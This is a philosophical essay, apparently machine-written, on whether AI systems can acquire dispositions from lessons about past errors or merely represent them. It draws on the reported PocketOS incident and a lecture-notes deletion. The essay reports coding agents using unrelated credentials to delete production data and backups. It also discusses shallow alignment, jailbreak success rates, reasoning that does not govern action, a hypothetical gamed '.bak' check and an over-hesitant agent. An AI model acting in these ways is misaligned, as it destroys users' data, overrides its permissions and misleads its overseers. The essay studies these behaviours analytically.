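# Whether AI systems can have dispositions shaped by lessons from past error, or only represent them

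## What it means to represent a lesson and to be disposed by it

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that answers text with text. When developers connect it to tools that let it open files, run commands and call outside services for a user, the industry calls it an AI agent. If a user asks an agent about a mistake it made, it will usually describe the mistake fluently and say what should have happened instead. Whether it acts differently afterwards is a separate question, because representing a piece of content is different from having a tendency to act in a certain way, a distinction philosophers worked on long before language models existed.

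On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. After hitting a credential problem in a test environment, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to be tied to the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups, though the hosting company, Railway, later restored the data. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action nobody requested. It added, in a passage Information Age quotes, that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

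The lesson is a good one, but the agent had already been working under a rule much like it. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, quotes the agent citing a system rule against destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so applying the rule to it meant going beyond the rule's wording. In its confession, the agent does this readily and rates the deletion as far worse than a forced overwrite of code. The confession is good evidence that the agent could state the lesson, but weak evidence of what went on inside it, since a model will produce an explanation for an angry customer whether or not it is accurate.

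In a simplified case, an agent deletes the only copy of a database. When asked about it, the agent says to back up the data before deleting anything. This is a lesson, meaning a general claim about how to act, drawn from a past error. What more would have to be true for the agent to have learned it?

### Representations and dispositions

To represent a lesson is to carry it as content. The agent can state it, or a program can retrieve it from storage, or a researcher can detect it in the model's internal activity. This is a loose notion, and stricter ones exist. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts an internal state R as representing a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Information" has its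 technical sense here:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, the average surprise at finding out which value it takes, and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains once one knows z. z carries information about R whenever H(R) is greater than H(R | z). That is easy to satisfy, so the other requirements must exclude most of what isn't representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink its printers had in stock, but a traveller navigates using only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman claims that the four requirements together are enough for representation and leaves open whether each is necessary.

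An agent can represent the lesson in Yetman's strict sense without acting on it. Yetman's account ties representation to behaviour, but that behaviour can be purely verbal. A state that reliably drives the agent's answers to questions about backups could meet all four requirements and still have no effect on what the agent does when it can run a delete command.

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing has struck it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that how often a disposition shows depends largely on how often its triggering conditions occur, and that this frequency does not measure the disposition itself. An agent that never gets another deletion job could still be disposed to back up before deleting.

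The obvious way to make this exact is the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do R in circumstances C if and only if it would do R if C occurred. The database agent is disposed to make a backup before deleting if it would make one when given a deletion job.

### Masks, finks and mimics

Most philosophers now think the simple analysis is false as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples.

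A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck. The wrapping doesn't seem to make the glass any less fragile, so the glass still has the disposition, and the wrapping stops it from showing. Philosophers call the wrapping a mask. If an agent had a settled tendency to back up data but its owner had given it no permission to write to any other disk, that restriction would mask the tendency in the same way.

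C. B. Martin's example of a fink is an imagined device attached to a dead electrical wire. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that moment. The wire would conduct if touched, yet until then it has no disposition to conduct. A reverse fink kills a live wire whenever something touches it, so the disposition vanishes when somebody tests it. Either version could plausibly occur with language models. Suppose the lesson sits in a note at the top of the text the agent is working from, and the software drops the oldest text when space runs out. The note stays in place all week. Then a deletion job arrives with hundreds of pages of logs attached, the software drops the note, and the agent deletes without making a copy. This is the reverse fink. A tester can just as easily produce the original version by accident, by asking the agent whether it remembers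 to back up before deleting. The question puts the lesson in view, and the agent makes a backup it would not otherwise have made.

Mimics produce the response associated with a disposition when the disposition is absent. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would end up broken if struck within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. Similarly, if a hosting company automatically takes a snapshot before every deletion, there is a backup each time the database agent deletes something, even though the agent did nothing to create it.

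The best-known repair is David Lewis's, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). On his account, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property, the causal basis, such that if the trigger came and the thing kept that property for long enough, the trigger and the property would together cause the response, with no other property of the thing needed to complete the cause. The live wire with the reversed device counts as disposed to conduct, because it would conduct if it kept its free electrons. Lewis handles masks and mimics by describing the trigger and the response more exactly. A poison is a substance that kills if swallowed without its antidote, and a fragile thing is one that breaks by the usual direct route and not by way of an eavesdropper. Others, including Sungho Choi, defend the simple analysis against all these cases in the same way. They say the packed glass is no longer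 disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis suspects that the dispute over masks may be only a difference in styles of book-keeping.

Which side is right matters little for the database agent. Both must specify the conditions under which the agent is supposed to make its backup (with permission to write, with enough time, without an order to the contrary), and both can agree that one failure under odd conditions does not prove the tendency absent. But Lewis's repair leaves a practical gap, because on his account an agent that loses its note whenever a large job arrives may well have a disposition to back up, and that disposition does not help the person whose data the agent deletes.

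### Knowing that and knowing how

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) gives the classic description of someone who has the content of a lesson without the tendency to act on it. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. He is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does happen to think of it, he may not recognise that it fits the position or see how to apply it. The PocketOS agent and its rule about git commands fit this description closely.

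Ryle describes the contrast as one between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He also separates the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". A man has only museum-possession of the distance from Oxford to Henley if he can recite it as part of a list but, when told how far a third town lies beyond Henley, cannot work out how far that town is from Oxford.

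Ryle went on to argue that knowing how can never reduce to knowing that, because the reduction would lead to an infinite regress. This is still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, intellectualists hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. One challenge to their view is the case of a beginner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes this but still can't swim. Many intellectualists answer that a swimmer grasps the same fact in a practical way that brings the ability with it, and the beginner does not. Critics find this idea of a practical way obscure. But nobody in the debate thinks that being able to recite the instructor's sentence is enough to swim, and the database agent's case requires only that point.

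### When a disposition comes from a lesson

An agent might back up its data for many reasons. Its tendency to do so is a lesson-shaped disposition, one it has because of the lesson's content, only if three conditions hold.

The tendency has to extend across the relevant cases. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how likely the response is under the triggering conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions will trigger it. Their example is a dog that sits very reliably, but only for its master. Similarly, an agent that always makes a copy before dropping a table in one brand of database, but never before wiping a cloud volume or a folder of documents, has a strong disposition with little robustness, even though the lesson applied to deleting anything. How much robustness is enough depends on what people rely on the agent for,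 and the threshold won't be precise.

The lesson must also have helped to cause the tendency. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the creature's skills without a day of practice. Similarly, two agents with identical behaviour and internals could both be disposed to back up, but if one came to be that way through the lesson and the other through a fluke, only the first learned to do it. Unlike "learned", some dispositional terms don't require a particular causal route. In Lewis's example, everyone calls HIV lethal even though it kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections become fatal.

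It must also be true that a different lesson would have produced a different tendency. Without this requirement, too much would count as learning. Suppose the angry exchange after the deletion makes the agent hesitant about everything, so that it asks permission to open files, stalls on trivial jobs and stops deleting data. The lesson was part of that exchange and helped to cause the change, but any scolding would have had the same effect, including one that told the agent to delete faster. Yetman makes the same distinction with the map of Toronto. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not in a way that depends on where the streets run. To find out whether a system exploits a representation, Yetman suggests altering the representation and checking whether behaviour changes as the new content would lead one to expect.

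This last requirement shares a weakness with the simple conditional analysis. An engineer might be ready to install the backup habit by hand if the agent draws the wrong lesson. A different lesson would then have led to the same behaviour, even though the engineer never intervened and the lesson alone produced the behaviour. The comparison therefore has to hold other influences fixed, much as Lewis holds the causal basis fixed.

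### Four combinations

Representation and disposition can each be present or absent, and the database agent could end up in any of four states.

An AI may both represent a lesson and be disposed by it. Such an AI states the lesson when asked, and it makes a copy before deleting data on both familiar and unfamiliar systems.

Like Ryle's chess player, the system may only represent the lesson. When asked about good practice, it can state the rule and even tell the story behind it, but at the next deletion job it proceeds as it did before.

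The agent may have the disposition without representing the lesson. Suppose developers train it on thousands of practice jobs and penalise every deletion that leaves no copy behind, without ever stating the rule in words. The agent now makes backups, but it may be unable to give a useful explanation of why, or may offer a reason unrelated to lost data. Ryle's comparison is a cook who has a knack for cooking but has never considered a general statement about it. Whether such a disposition is also lesson-shaped depends on how it arose. It is if the developers drew the lesson from the lost database and designed the practice jobs to fit it, but not if the agent picked up the habit by copying scripts whose writers happened to make backups.

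A system may also neither represent a lesson nor be disposed by it. It then deletes data without making a copy and, when asked, doesn't identify this as a mistake. This is probably rare in current models for a lesson as common as "back up first", because their training text repeats it so often. It is much more likely for a narrow lesson, such as that the test volume and the live database are tied together at one company.

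The maxim is common, and an agent that could have stated it before deleting anything gives no evidence of learning by stating it afterwards. For a familiar lesson like this, only a change in what the agent does could show that it learned from the error.

### Weights, context and notes

In a system built around a language model, a lesson can sit in three places.

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that are set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. To produce a reply, the model runs the input text through a long calculation that uses the weights but does not change them. Developers change the weights in a separate process, comparing the model's outputs with a target or a score and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Fine-tuning applies this process to an already trained model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks.

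The context is the text a model can use when it produces an answer, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of commands it has run. A lesson in the context can change the model's behaviour immediately, without training. The effect lasts as long as the lesson stays in the context.

External notes are files or databases outside the model. The agent or a person writes the lesson down, and in a later session the software copies it into the model's context. Notes can outlast any conversation, but they affect the model only when they are in its context.

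A deployed model with fixed weights therefore does not change through its own mistakes. The PocketOS confession was text in one conversation. A new session starts from the same weights without that text, as do the copies serving other customers at the same time. For the error to affect later behavior, somebody has to carry it forward in a note or in further training data.

After the PocketOS deletion, a Claude agent asked to update page numbers deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and apologised for its carelessness. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes a reader's joke that the important thing is that "Claude has learned a lesson". That might be true within the conversation, since the apology stays in view and could make the agent more careful, but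 it is not true of Claude more generally unless someone carried the lesson beyond that conversation. Still, the second deletion does not prove that nothing from the first had reached the model. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* could not establish which Claude model Baude was using, and notes that this agent seems to have deleted the files by accident, whereas the one at PocketOS chose to delete.

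Notes also raise the question of whose disposition it is. Lewis holds that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties. He describes Willie, a weakling and pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who picks on Willie will come to grief, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. Similarly, if an agent backs up its data only because of an instruction in its notes, the model by itself is disposed to follow notes, and the disposition to back up belongs to the model and the notes together. Lewis allows that a system of two parts can have dispositions of its own. A customer who deals only with the whole system may not care about the difference, but it matters once somebody copies the model without its notes or edits the notes.

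### A lesson from history

The database agent made its own mistake, and the right response to it is fairly clear. Other lessons come from errors the system did not make. For example, societies confident of their morals have been badly wrong, so present moral certainty deserves caution. The usual evidence is slave-owning societies, where many of the most educated people confidently defended slavery as natural or divinely sanctioned.

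A language model can easily state this lesson, because its training text is full of the history and of people drawing the moral. It is much harder to say what having the disposition would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates everyday dispositional words such as "fragile", which leave the trigger and response unstated, from explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break in response to being struck". "Cautious about moral certainty" is an everyday description. It could be made explicit in at least two ways, and a model could have either disposition without the other. One might be that when a user asks for a verdict on a practice that nearly everyone now accepts, the model looks for considerations that a later age might hold against it and states its confidence accordingly. The other would concern action, for instance a reluctance to help lock today's moral opinions into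 arrangements that later generations could not undo.

A more cautious model does not always follow the lesson more closely. A model that hedged on every moral question, including whether slavery was wrong, would have given up the premise that the lesson follows from.

The causal requirement is difficult here too. One can at least compare the database agent before and after, but the historical lesson was probably in the model's training text from the beginning, mixed in with everything else. If the model hedges on moral questions, the record of past societies may have had little to do with it, because developers also train models to avoid taking sides on contested topics, which could produce much the same sentences. The caution would count as shaped by the lesson only if it depended on the content of the historical record, so that a model trained on a record in which confident societies had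 mostly been right would be less cautious.

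## The view that AI systems only represent lessons

The philosophers who come closest to this view write about virtue, responsibility and the training that makes chatbots safe, and rarely about lessons from error. Their work on these topics leads them to doubt that a language model could learn from a mistake the way a person does. Their arguments are independent of each other, and some of these philosophers concede that AI systems have dispositions.

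### Habit and practical wisdom

Aristotle held that people become good largely through practice, a process philosophers call habituation. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. He compares someone who only listens to moral theory to a patient who listens carefully to the doctor but follows none of the doctor's orders.

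Practice has to shape feeling as well as behaviour. Groff and Symons explain in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that good character, for Aristotle, means reliably having the right emotional reactions to events, together with a general desire to act well. A man who hands in a lost wallet while wishing he could keep it does not yet have good character. But good feelings don't always tell a person what to do, so he also needs *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, to work out the right course in a particular situation. Aristotle reserves full virtue for people who have both. Someone with good habits alone has what he calls natural virtue. Groff and Symons illustrate the difference with a comparison from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, in which nice adolescents want to do the right thing as much as a mature adult does but can't always tell what it is.

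Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could reach the adolescents' level. Habits are regular, so developers might train a system on many praiseworthy decisions until it followed, in effect, the principle that y is, with some probability, the proper response in circumstances x. The system would have no feelings, but it would act as though it had the right ones. They deny that it could go further. Practical wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead, and they hold that no set of rules or generalisations captures this. The only rule that covers every case is to do what the wise person would do, and that doesn't help anyone who isn't already wise.

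Suppose the database agent has learned to back up before deleting, and a customer asks the company to erase everything it holds about her. Making a copy first would defeat the purpose. Developers could add erasure requests to the training examples as an exception, but a court might have ordered the company to preserve some of those records. Groff and Symons think new cases like this will always arise in practical life. In their example, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to hear all his life. An adolescent may insist that a promise is a promise, and they expect a trained system to be no better at ranking the two considerations. They ask whether a system that learned respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another would need a third set to learn which applies, and whether that training would itself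 need ranking.

This regress is a weaker objection than it looks, because people would face it too if they decided which principle matters more by consulting a further rule. Groff and Symons say that wise people escape it through practical wisdom, but wise people have practical wisdom by definition. That leaves open whether training could produce an ability to weigh principles without a master rule. Their example of a rule-trained system is Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that followed 19 rules and could not weigh them against each other, which is weak evidence about training in general. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu agrees with them that a system can imitate a moral agent without being one. But according to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she argues that transformer models, the kind of network behind current chatbots,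 supply a functional equivalent of practical judgement.

A better reply sets aside practical wisdom and points out that people also act mostly from habit. A database administrator who once lost a client's data may now make a copy before every deletion without deliberating, and most people would say she had learned her lesson. Groff and Symons accept the premise, writing that in many situations a person with sound habits can act virtuously without deliberate choice. But a habit is a disposition, and if the administrator has hers because of the lesson's content, then the lesson shaped that disposition. So even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that an AI system cannot have full virtue. A system with only good habits would still do more than recite lessons. Groff and Symons would not count practical wisdom as a disposition in the ordinary sense, because they think treating it as a response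 to a trigger reduces it to habit.

The sceptic can still argue that a habit will continue where its lesson no longer applies, unless something in the system detects this. With a habit of making backups, this is an occasional nuisance. But nearly every use of the lesson that past societies were wrongly certain of their morals requires a judgement about which present certainties deserve doubt. An agent that had only the habit would doubt either everything or whatever was doubted in its training examples.

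### Conforming to a norm and adhering to it

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. A van that can't go faster than 50 miles an hour conforms to a 60 limit, but nobody would say that it respects the limit. Fleig-Goldstein thinks adherence requires a commitment. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he says that a person committed to a norm must be ready to criticise himself or accept criticism when he falls short, and to try to do better. A committed person can therefore break the norm, and others can hold him to account for breaking it only when he does. A commitment is also more than a tendency to acquire further tendencies, since a person might be disposed to become a compulsive user of social media without thinking that he ought to.

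On this account, learning from a mistake involves treating it as one's own, and several philosophers deny that a language model can do that. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks the same is true of language models, whose outputs get their meaning from designers and readers. On his view, a model has no standpoint from which to endorse or disown an output, and choosing words partly at random from a probability distribution doesn't supply one. If he is right, the PocketOS agent malfunctioned and then produced a text that reads like a confession, but it never made an error or owned up to one.

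Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a theory of language in the tradition of Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. On this theory, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and that the speaker can be asked to justify. They argue that people use models within this practice, but the models do not take part in it. They reject Reto Gubelmann's view that training on human feedback already brings models into norm-governed practices. When an output gets a bad score, they argue, training adjusts the model's parameters, but the system does not understand the score as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. In their view, responsibility for what the model produces stays with the people who design, operate and use it.

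Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, draws a similar distinction between moral conformity and moral ownership. Ownership requires a system to attribute conduct to itself and to revise its own principles. A military drone that gets better in training at avoiding medics has only found a way to earn more points. Lu thinks that current models lack ownership, but sets out functional conditions for it that a later system could meet. Lu compares this possible change to one that happened with board games. Observers explained Deep Blue's chess by its brute search and the rules its makers had supplied, but AlphaGo and its successors found strategies that professional Go players then studied, and it became natural to credit them with understanding the game. Keshet's argument rules out such a change for any system that learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text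 by sampling.

One response is that accountability is a status people confer, so it is a mistake to look for it inside the system. Ward notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that states and corporations can be legal persons. Courts fine companies without first looking for an inner standpoint. Mark Coeckelbergh has defended a social account of moral agency along these lines. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) considers his account but argues against treating AI systems as moral agents, because a moral agent must be open to dissuasion and developers can as easily build a system that ignores incentives as one that responds to them. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) also denies that AI systems are moral agents. It takes a functional view, on which a moral agent is whatever people can hold responsible, and argues that AI systems do not meet that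 standard.

The status reply succeeds as a defence, because if accountability depends on how people treat a system, we can't infer anything about what the system tends to do from a lack of accountability. But the reply gives no reason to think that a system has learned anything. A court could fine the database agent, and the agent might go on deleting data as before.

Part of the sceptics' case also rests on consciousness. Floridi and colleagues hold that only a conscious agent can give reasons and make commitments. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the main capacities needed for moral agency, including responsiveness to moral reasons, do not require consciousness. If Semler is right, sceptics have to show that models lack one of those capacities, and not only that they lack experience.

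Fleig-Goldstein, who is not a sceptic, offers a way to test for commitment without settling what goes on inside the system. He argues that a system is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when someone changes those limits. He calls this capacity meta-reflection. The conditions under which this capacity breaks down are the bounds of the commitment, and one system is more strongly committed than another if its bounds are a proper subset of the other's. For example, a vegan who would eat meat only to avoid starving is more committed than one who would also eat it to be polite to a host.

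He finds by this test that language models have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6, which he counts as a modest commitment to getting things right. To show the limits, he cites image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, then often apologised and drew another when users pointed out the mistake. Newer models handle such requests better, but he thinks a system that keeps apologising while repeating the error has reached the limit of its commitment. He also mentions the guilty look of dogs, which studies have found even in dogs that have done nothing wrong, apparently because they expect a scolding. An agent's confession to an angry customer might likewise be a response to the customer's anger rather than to its own error.

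His test is very permissive. He accepts that a toaster clever enough to fetch its own bread would be committed to making toast. A sceptic can fairly object that he has changed the subject, because Bilgrami's description included self-criticism and the test replaces it with performance under pressure. But the test still requires doing better afterwards, and whether a lesson has changed a disposition depends on that. The sceptic can still say that a system may improve after correction without taking responsibility for anything, but it doesn't follow that the correction had no effect. Fleig-Goldstein's positive verdict is also limited, because he considers only what deployed models do with the text they are given and leaves aside changes to their weights.

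### Shallow dispositions

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, accepts that models have dispositions and describes how developers instil them. After a model's first training on text, people compare several of its answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A separate model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the separate model scores highly. The raters look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and Millière describes each of these norms in terms of dispositions, such as a tendency to carry out instructions or to decline dangerous requests. He agrees that the method makes models much less likely to misbehave in ordinary use, but argues that the dispositions it produces are shallow.

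They are shallow partly because the training makes the model's earlier capacities harder to reach but doesn't remove them. Millière cites evidence that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer to a sensitive request, and that a little further training can bring the old behaviour back. He puts more weight on the fact that the training reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of input. A model that has learned to refuse one dangerous request will usually refuse similar ones, but it may not refuse a request unlike anything in the training examples. In Kasirzadeh and McGeer's terms, this is a strong disposition with little robustness, though they think AI systems can have real skills.

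The weakness shows most clearly when norms conflict. Millière uses an example from W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident. A person can weigh the two duties and conclude that he should break the promise. People often skip this step, especially when they are tired or rushed, but they can stop and think. Millière argues that an ordinary language model cannot weigh norms in this way. If two of its trained tendencies conflict, the wording of the request determines which one it follows. The database agent, for example, might have one tendency to make backups and another to finish quickly for an anxious user. If a user wrote that the job was desperately urgent, the agent would delete without making a copy because the words about urgency were the stronger cue, not because it had judged that the urgency outweighed the risk.

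This criticism is different from saying that the agent only represents the lesson. The agent tends to make backups and may also be able to explain why they matter, but its explanation does not control the tendency. If the developers chose the training examples because of the lost database, the tendency could even exist because of the lesson. The tendency would still apply too narrowly, and the agent would do no reasoning that could extend it. Millière's argument therefore gives much less support than it first seems to for the view that AI systems only represent lessons.

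Another objection to this view is that developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps often look like deliberation. Millière holds that a model truly deliberates only if it notices conflicts between norms, including in unfamiliar settings, judges how much each norm matters in the case at hand, settles the conflict on principle, and acts on the result. He tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that its written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern that its final answer did not reflect. R1 represented the concern, but the concern seemed to have little effect on what the model did. Other researchers have directly measured a similar gap between what models know and what they do.

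Millière is more hopeful about a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Developers first train a model to refer to the relevant safety policies in its reasoning, then use another model with access to the policies to reward better reasoning. In OpenAI's o1, this reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. The other results he reports for o1 are mixed. On one benchmark, it did better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, but still failed against 28 per cent of attempts that used the most effective known methods of bypassing its safeguards. On a public testing platform, people bypassed o1's safeguards slightly more often than GPT-4o's.

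Developers have since replaced R1 and o1, which were early reasoning models, with more capable ones, so these results are weak evidence about what current models do. Millière also does not claim that the problem is permanent, since he calls training in explicit deliberation a promising direction. The reply therefore succeeds against the view that training can only produce shallow dispositions, but it does not show that a model's written reasoning governs its conduct.

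Keshet would not accept even that. He argues that a model which writes several lines of reasoning and picks the most frequent or most consistent one has not recognised anything as a reason. He infers this from how models produce text, not from how they behave, so it is hard to see what a model could do to count against it. Yetman's test is more useful for the database agent because it checks whether the agent's actions change with what it writes down. If the agent writes that no backup exists and deletes the data anyway, its reasoning did not affect what it did. If it stops when it finds no backup and goes ahead when it finds one, its reasoning may be affecting its actions, although it could also be reacting directly to the missing backup.

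The sceptic has one more answer to the point about human habits. Millière notes that deliberation gradually reshapes people's intuitions, so an employee who has thought carefully about a few suspicious requests for access will later refuse such requests without thinking. The administrator's habit of making backups may have formed in this way, whereas a model's habits come from scores that somebody else assigned. This describes preference training fairly, but it fits deliberative alignment less well, because that training rewards answers the model reached by reasoning about a policy, and the resulting tendency might come partly from that reasoning.

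## The view that AI systems can have dispositions shaped by lessons

A thing can have a disposition without being aware of it. Contagiousness, one of Kasirzadeh and McGeer's examples, is a disposition to infect others under certain conditions, and many contagious people don't know they are ill. The database agent could likewise tend to make a copy before deleting, even if the sceptics are right that it has no feelings and no standpoint of its own. The view that lessons can shape an AI system's dispositions needs only two more claims, that training can give a model such a tendency and that the tendency can depend on the lesson's content.

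The claim about training is fairly easy to support. A model uses the same weights for every input, so adjusting them after one example also changes what the model would do with new inputs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one test the researchers left every game that began with a particular one of them out of the training data. The model did as well in those games as in the others.

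Training doesn't always have this effect. Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. For a long time it got every training example right but did badly on new sums, because it had memorised the answers. Later it learned a general method and got new sums right too. Anyone who looked only at the training examples would have seen no difference. Likewise, an agent that makes backups in all its practice jobs may have learned to make them only in those jobs.

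The Othello experiment also bears on whether content matters. Li and colleagues built a probe, a separate program that reads a model's activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input) and uses them to predict what is on each square. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to fit a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board. This check, of the kind Yetman recommends, shows that a trained model's behaviour can depend on what its internal states represent. But the experiment tested representations of board positions, not of lessons, and other researchers have found that Othello-GPT also relies on many narrow rules of thumb.

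### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a theory of how learning can make content matter. He worried that beliefs might cause actions without their content playing any part. *It Is What You Think*, a paper on whether the content of thoughts has causal power, quotes his comparison with a brick that breaks a window, where the brick's having been made in Hoboken is irrelevant to why the window broke. Similarly, the state that carries a lesson in the database agent might help cause a backup without its being about backups playing any part.

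Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. A triggering cause explains why a piece of behaviour happens now, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger leads to that behaviour rather than another. Suppose a rat lives in a box where pressing a bar delivers food, but only while a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state that occurs when the light is on, but at first this state has no connection with pressing the bar. Conditioning creates the connection. Afterwards the light triggers the pressing, but the connection exists because the state occurred when the light was on and pressing brought food only then. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state to control behaviour because of what the state indicates.

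He defines indication strictly. A state S indicates a condition F if, given certain fixed background conditions,

P(F | S) = 1

so that F always holds when S occurs. An indicator can't be wrong, whereas a representation can, so indication alone is not representation. A state comes to represent F when it acquires the function of indicating F, and it acquires that function when learning recruits it. If a knock on the head later produced the state in the dark, the rat would be misrepresenting the light.

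This is close to the requirement that a lesson-shaped disposition exist because of the lesson's content, but the rat's state indicates a circumstance, and nothing in the rat represents the general rule that pressing brings food when the light is on. The rat's behaviour fits the rule because the apparatus enforced it. If Dretske's account is right, a system could acquire a tendency that fits a lesson without representing the lesson, like the agent whose developers penalised careless deletions and never put the rule into words.

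### Whether gradient descent meets his condition

Developers train language models by gradient descent. They calculate a loss L, which measures how bad the model's output was, and change each weight w slightly in the direction that would have reduced it:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size, and developers repeat the procedure over very many examples. Suppose the database agent's network already has an internal state that tends to occur when a job would destroy the only copy of something. If developers penalise deletions that leave no copy, strengthening the link between this state and making a backup will reduce the loss much more than strengthening a link from a state that occurs at random. So the state comes to control the agent's behaviour because of what it correlates with, much as the rat's state did.

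Goldstein and Levinstein make a related argument about theories on which a state's content depends on what a process selected it for. They treat gradient descent as a form of selection, since weight settings that reduce error persist. They concede that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but they don't think this matters. For Dretske's account, gradient descent is more comparable to conditioning than to natural selection, because natural selection works on a population, whereas gradient descent repeatedly changes one network in response to what that network did.

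Hardly any state in a network would meet Dretske's definition if P(F | S) had to be exactly 1. The same is probably true of animals, though, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that other theorists require only that the state make the condition more probable. Godfrey-Smith (1992) makes a more general criticism in *Indication and adaptation*. He argues that Dretske can't get representation by combining correlation with function, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. If he is right, we can't use Dretske's account to say what the agent's state represents. Training could still have given the state its control because of what it correlated with.

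In practice, training may recruit the wrong state. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that it can be hard to tell which features of its training data a system has picked up on. If, in the practice jobs, every database without a copy happened to have "prod" in its name, a state that indicated the name would reduce the loss just as well. The agent would then have learned from its training to back up databases with "prod" in their names, rather than databases without a copy.

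### Whether the trainer's target does the work

A critic can say that the trainer learned the lesson and the network didn't. A thermostat turns on the heating when a metal strip bends, but only because an engineer knew that cold bends the strip and wired it to the switch. Likewise, the developers of the database agent drew the lesson themselves, wrote a score that penalises careless deletions, and adjusted the network until it scored well. On this account, the lesson explains what the network does only by explaining why the developers chose that score.

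The thermostat is a weak comparison because its engineer has to know which part responds to temperature, while developers usually don't know which states in a large network track whether a copy exists. Training finds or produces such a state because it correlates with the penalties. Developers choose the penalties, but an experimenter also chooses the rat's feeding schedule, and nobody concludes from this that only the experimenter has learned anything.

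The objection is much stronger when the agent can meet the target without following the lesson. Suppose the scoring program only checks for a file whose name ends in ".bak". The agent could learn to create an empty file with that ending and then delete the data. Developers who had drawn a different lesson but used the same check would have got the same behaviour, so the tendency would not depend on the lesson. Kasirzadeh and McGeer similarly ask whether a game-playing system that improves after its mistakes understands why one strategy works better or is only optimising its rewards.

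The critic's objection is weaker when the lesson reaches the model as text. Developers who train a model to predict the words of accident reports use the same procedure whatever the reports conclude. If training on a report that recommends making a copy leads to different conduct than training on one that recommends asking the owner, the difference must come from what the reports say. The critic can call the text itself the target, but the text contains the lesson, so crediting the target means crediting the lesson too. Researchers would need experiments to determine whether this kind of training does change conduct.

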